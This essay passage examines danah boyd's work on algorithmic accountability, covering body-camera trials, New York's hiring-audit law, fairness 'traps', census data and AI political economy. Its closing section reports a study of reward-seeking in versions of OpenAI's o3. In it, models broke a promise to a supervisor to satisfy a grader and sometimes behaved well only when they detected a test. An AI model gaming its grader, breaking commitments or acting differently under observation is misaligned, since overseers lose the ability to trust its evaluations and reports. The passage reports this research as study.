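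A much larger trial took place in Washington, where boyd gave her lecture. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear cameras or go without. They found very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force and on civilian complaints. Officers without cameras sometimes worked beside officers who had them, which could have hidden part of an effect, but probably not an effect as large as the one in Rialto.

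*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies. Cameras had no consistent effect on the use of force, but they seemed to reduce complaints against officers. There were also signs that force might fall where officers had less discretion over when to record, which would again make the rules of use more important than the equipment.

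So boyd was right to doubt the hope placed in police cameras. But that hope was based partly on the Rialto trial, and a police chief who had read only that trial in 2015 would have had good grounds for buying cameras. Building assessment into a system has to mean repeating the assessment in other places and being willing to stop using the system if it doesn't work.

### Does compulsory assessment work?

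New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires something like boyd's assessment for software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool before using it.

The central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate it for sex and for race or ethnicity, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws. In some circumstances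 the auditor may use other employers' data or test data, so readers may learn little from the published ratio about how this employer's own applicants fared.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the researchers worked at Data & Society, the institute boyd founded. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law and how many had no tool that it covers.

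The city's own checks have not helped much. Its consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance with the law. When the New York State Comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025, auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

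New York has tried a version of compulsory assessment in which the companies decide whether the rule applies to them, a bad result has no automatic consequence, and officials rarely check. I would not conclude from New York's experience that compulsory assessment cannot work.

### Seeing a system and changing it

boyd said that opening the black box was not enough, without explaining why. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, fill in much of the argument. Kate Crawford was boyd's co-author on the 2012 article about big data. They argue that people often treat seeing a system as if it were the same as understanding and governing it. Code may be too complex to follow, or may change before anyone has finished reading it. Even an outsider who understands it perfectly may have no power over the people who run it, in which case disclosure can leave the harm where it was.

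Chicago's list was fairly open by police standards. The city published data on the scores, with names removed, for anyone to download. But the data could not show which officers had looked someone up or what they did next, and the police department did not monitor this either. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores, and according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, they had still not given the department the model by August 2019, when the police decided to end the programme.

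Loris wasn't a secret either. It had a public website from March 2018, and Crisis Text Line called the relationship "open and public". Nearly four years passed before a news story made enough people angry, and the board then acted within three days. Publicity worked because the service depends on strangers who trust it in a crisis and volunteers who can leave. People with a police risk score have no similar power over the police, and an employer with hundreds of applicants can usually do without those who withdraw after reading its audit.

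## How did boyd carry the argument over to AI?

By September 2017, boyd thought the term "big data" was going out of use. She said people had come to associate it with Big Brother, and many had switched to "artificial intelligence" to mean much the same things. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Risks and Rewards of Big Data, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* (2017), she defined AI as a set of business and social processes in which people train a decision-making algorithm on large amounts of information and use the results.

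### Amplifying the past

Machine learning is "always trying to amplify the past", boyd told the interviewer. Her example was an employer that wants software to find applicants like its most successful staff. If the firm has favoured people who live near the office and have never taken time off to care for a child or parent, the software will recommend more of them.

In 2015 boyd had said that biased data give results "just as biased". The claim that bias is always amplified is stronger, and the word "always" overstates it. She herself described a counterexample, in which the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues adjusted the data behind retailers' hiring software so that it relied on performance and not on sex, race or proxies for them. boyd also said that white Americans were far more likely than Black Americans to use and sell drugs, but the health surveys behind the Oakland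 simulation suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally.

In the interview, boyd gave a reason for her doubts about transparency that is missing from the lecture. She said that even with the code and the data in front of them, the most sophisticated computer scientists disagree about what a system is doing. She wanted openness about the system's purpose instead. A child protection agency, for example, might use its records and almost the same software either to decide which children to take from their parents or to find families that would stay together if they got help now.

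She was also wary of relying on a human to catch the machine's mistakes. Her colleague Madeleine Elish had studied airline pilots, who seldom fly by hand but must take over when the autopilot fails. Elish called such a person a "liability sponge", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

### Five traps

Two years later, Selbst, boyd, Friedler and two co-authors turned these concerns into advice for computer scientists in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They argue that researchers who try to make machine learning fair usually examine only a program, its inputs and its outputs, but that fairness is a property of a court or workplace, of which the program is only one part. "Sociotechnical" means treating a technology together with the people, rules and institutions around it. The paper names five traps that researchers can fall into when they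 leave these out.

- **Framing:** leaving out part of the system that decides the outcome, such as the people who act on a prediction.
- **Portability:** moving a tool from one social setting to another where its assumptions no longer hold.
- **Formalism:** taking a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and political disagreement.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already there.
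- **Solutionism:** assuming that the best answer must involve technology.

The paper illustrates the framing trap with bail. A risk score estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but a judge decides whether to release that person. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of every 100 white defendants and 70 of every 100 Black defendants. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they also detain 10% of the white defendants and 30% of the Black defendants whom the tool would release. They therefore release 63 of every 100 white defendants and 49 of every 100 Black defendants. The tool's makers could truthfully guarantee equal recommendations, but the court would still treat the groups differently.

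New York's impact ratio has the same weakness when an auditor calculates it from a hiring tool's scores, because recruiters then decide whom to hire. The remedy is to measure what happens to defendants or applicants, which takes more work, partly because judges differ between courts. Selbst and colleagues accept that a tool designed around one court's habits will not transfer easily to the next, although programmers learn early to value reusable code.

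Their example of formalism is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica found that its error rates differed by race, while its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true. Suppose police will rearrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and 80% of its flags are correct in each group. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in A who will not be rearrested (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in B (5%).

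No calculation can settle which of these comparisons matters more. It depends largely on how much harm a mistake does. A wrongly flagged defendant may go to jail, whereas an employer whose résumé screen passes an unsuitable applicant wastes an interview. Sometimes the reason for a decision matters more than the outcome. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may not be.

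In the lecture, boyd had called for assessment without saying what to assess. The 2019 paper partly answers this by proposing to assess the whole decision, including the people who make it.

### How data are made

boyd had meanwhile begun to study what makes people accept data as legitimate, and spent four years inside the US Census Bureau. She describes this in *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), an interview that she gave in Edinburgh in November 2024. The census was a good choice because so much depends on it, including each state's seats in Congress and a large share of federal funding.

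An episode from 2018 shows how the question had changed. In July the bureau asked its data users which figures they needed and for how small an area. According to Bouk and boyd, in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, it did not tell them that it was preparing a major change in how it produced those figures. A month later its chief scientist, John Abowd, announced a move to "formal privacy", in which statisticians add controlled amounts of random error to the published tables so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. A village of 40 people might appear as 37 or 44.

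A mayor who had taken the old figures as fact now had to accept that the bureau altered its figures on purpose to protect people's answers. The bureau could still lose the trust of those who relied on the numbers, which is a different problem from prejudice in the records. boyd and Chuncheng Liu later wrote a paper from the premise that "all data are fake, but some are useful", as she puts it in *Fake Data, Upcoming Book, and the Political Economy of AI* (boyd, 2026).

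Her book about the 2020 census, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, came out in September 2026. She had observed and interviewed hundreds of civil servants as they worked through a pandemic, a disputed schedule and political attacks on their methods. She calls this "Jenga politics", after the game in which players pull blocks from a tower and stack them on top. In *1 month until new book!* (boyd, 2026), she writes that high-stakes data get their legitimacy from the social fabric around them, not from anything in the data, and that the politics of data will affect AI too. In a podcast interview about the book, also titled *Data Are Made, Not Found* (O'Neill, 2026), she and O'Neill also discussed how AI depends on civic data and on what communities know.

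In the 2015 lecture, boyd's concern was that data recorded a prejudiced society, which suggested that somebody could correct the data. boyd's later work on the census makes that remedy look less simple, because any correction is another decision about whom to count and how, and other people have to accept it. This idea may be harder to apply to AI models, because companies train many of them on text from millions of people who never agreed to a common procedure. boyd also seems to go too far in saying that nothing in the data makes them legitimate. A census that missed a tenth of the population would have trouble keeping the public's trust once other records revealed the gap.

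### The money behind AI

By 2024 boyd was as impatient with other critics as with the industry. She told Doyuran that she had always loathed cycles of hype and fear, and that many of her peers, even dear friends, now wrote as if AI's future were fixed. That view is technological determinism, the belief that a technology itself determines its effects on society.

boyd made the point with a joke, complaining that the documentary *The Social Dilemma* had used the bicycle as an example of something that could only have turned out one way. Sociologists of technology often teach the history of the bicycle because early makers built very different machines, and social groups with different needs helped decide which design won.

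In a lecture in Oxford on 15 June 2026, boyd applied the same criticism to her own generation. She writes in the abstract that early internet enthusiasts were hopeful and naive, and that they watched what young people, hobbyists and activists were doing online but paid too little attention to how the rich and powerful were narrowing the possible futures (Oxford Internet Institute, *OII 25th Anniversary Public Lecture. Dreaming of a Networked World*, 2026). She calls sociotechnical futures "never inevitable" and says that what AI will become is still unknown.

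The fullest account of her present view is a conference paper from the same month. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) describe AI as a project through which investors, executives and politicians build up wealth and power. They argue that much criticism of AI helps this project. In their view, debates about what AI is, whether its advance is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it are "decoys" that draw attention away from the deals over chips, data centres and capital. Decoys need not be deliberate, and well-meaning critics have created some of them.

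Regulation is probably their most surprising example. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license developers of AI models. Vertesi and colleagues point out that established companies often gain from rules they help write, because newcomers find them harder to meet. They prefer the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which limits what dominant companies can do to others, over its AI Act, which often leaves firms to assess the risks of their own products. They also suggest higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement.

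boyd's distrust of technical fixes has not changed since 2015. As she writes in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (boyd, 2026), "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances". But in 2015 she wanted the public to learn how these systems worked, and in 2019 she and Janet Vertesi were telling computer scientists how to pursue fairness better. The two of them now write that fairness in a particular dataset "means little" while a small elite holds so much power. Biased algorithms still do reprehensible harm, in their view, but even attention to that harm can serve the project.

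This usefully widens the argument. At Crisis Text Line, for example, the decisive step was a commercial licence. But the paper doesn't measure how far debates about bias or safety have displaced scrutiny of finance, and people can pursue both. Breaking up a monopoly also wouldn't correct a biased bail score, because ten small companies could each sell courts a version of the same product.

The argument also comes close to the determinism that boyd criticises. If rules, rival companies, public consultation and criticism can all strengthen the project, it is hard to see what would count as resisting it. Vertesi and colleagues write that "the game is rigged", but they insist that people can still change the outcome.

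boyd has returned to teenagers too, with a team led by Michele Ybarra. In February 2026 she reported that in early focus groups some young people saw AI as another way in which adults were trying to destroy their future. By June there were new data on teenagers' attitudes, which she called "a doozy" without giving figures. These are preliminary findings, and focus groups, like the MySpace interviews, cannot show how many teenagers feel this way.

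### Capable does not mean inevitable

Telling a company that AI will soon do most office work, so it must buy now, combines a forecast about ability with a claim that nobody has a choice. boyd's criticism applies to the claim about choice. It gives no reason to think AI is weak, and current models can write working software on their own. A hospital or a court may still decide not to use one, or to use it only for some work.

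Vertesi and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. They write that the lasting effects of AI will come from networks of power, not from the capabilities of "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". That description badly understates what current systems can do. A model that can do a programmer's work changes what its owners can do, so its capabilities are part of the power that Vertesi and colleagues want to explain.

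### Faults that come from training

In the lecture, boyd described biases that a system picks up from society's records. Training can also create new faults. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined one such fault in versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

OpenAI trained o3 partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Observers can't distinguish the two from the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

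To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents had to cover both parties because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might generalize them to everyone else.

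The researchers then gave each copy a programming task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

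Without the documents, the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty made the big difference, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

The researchers also used trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested four versions from the same training run. On average over 14 programming tests, the grader's preference had more influence as training went on, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. This makes it less likely that later versions were just more responsive to documents of any kind.

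The evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks, so it doesn't show how often the released o3 behaved like this. It is still a problem for boyd's 2015 argument, because the early and late versions had the same origin and differed only in how much practice they had with graders. Less prejudiced training text would not have removed that difference. boyd told the Carnegie Council that machines make only "the decisions that are programmed for them to make", but this model broke a promise without anyone programming it to. Her question about what a system's designers are optimising for comes much closer to the cause.

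Reward-seeking also complicates the assessment she asked for. A police camera works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but a reward-seeking model may behave well because it detects signs of a test. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that did this. An assessor could then approve a model that behaves differently when nobody is checking.

Vertesi and colleagues wrote before this study appeared, but their approach suggests a reply. People chose the tasks, wrote the rules for the grader and decided how long to train. People will also decide whether to release a model and what work to give it. A company may have reason to reward finished tasks over admissions of failure, because customers pay for finished tasks.

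That is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but it doesn't explain why practice with a grader had this effect or how to prevent it. A university or charity that ran the same training might well end up with a similar model. The evidence also fits poorly with the idea that safety research is a decoy, because OpenAI's own staff helped to show that one of its training runs had made a model's honesty depend more on the grader, and critics can now use that finding against the company.
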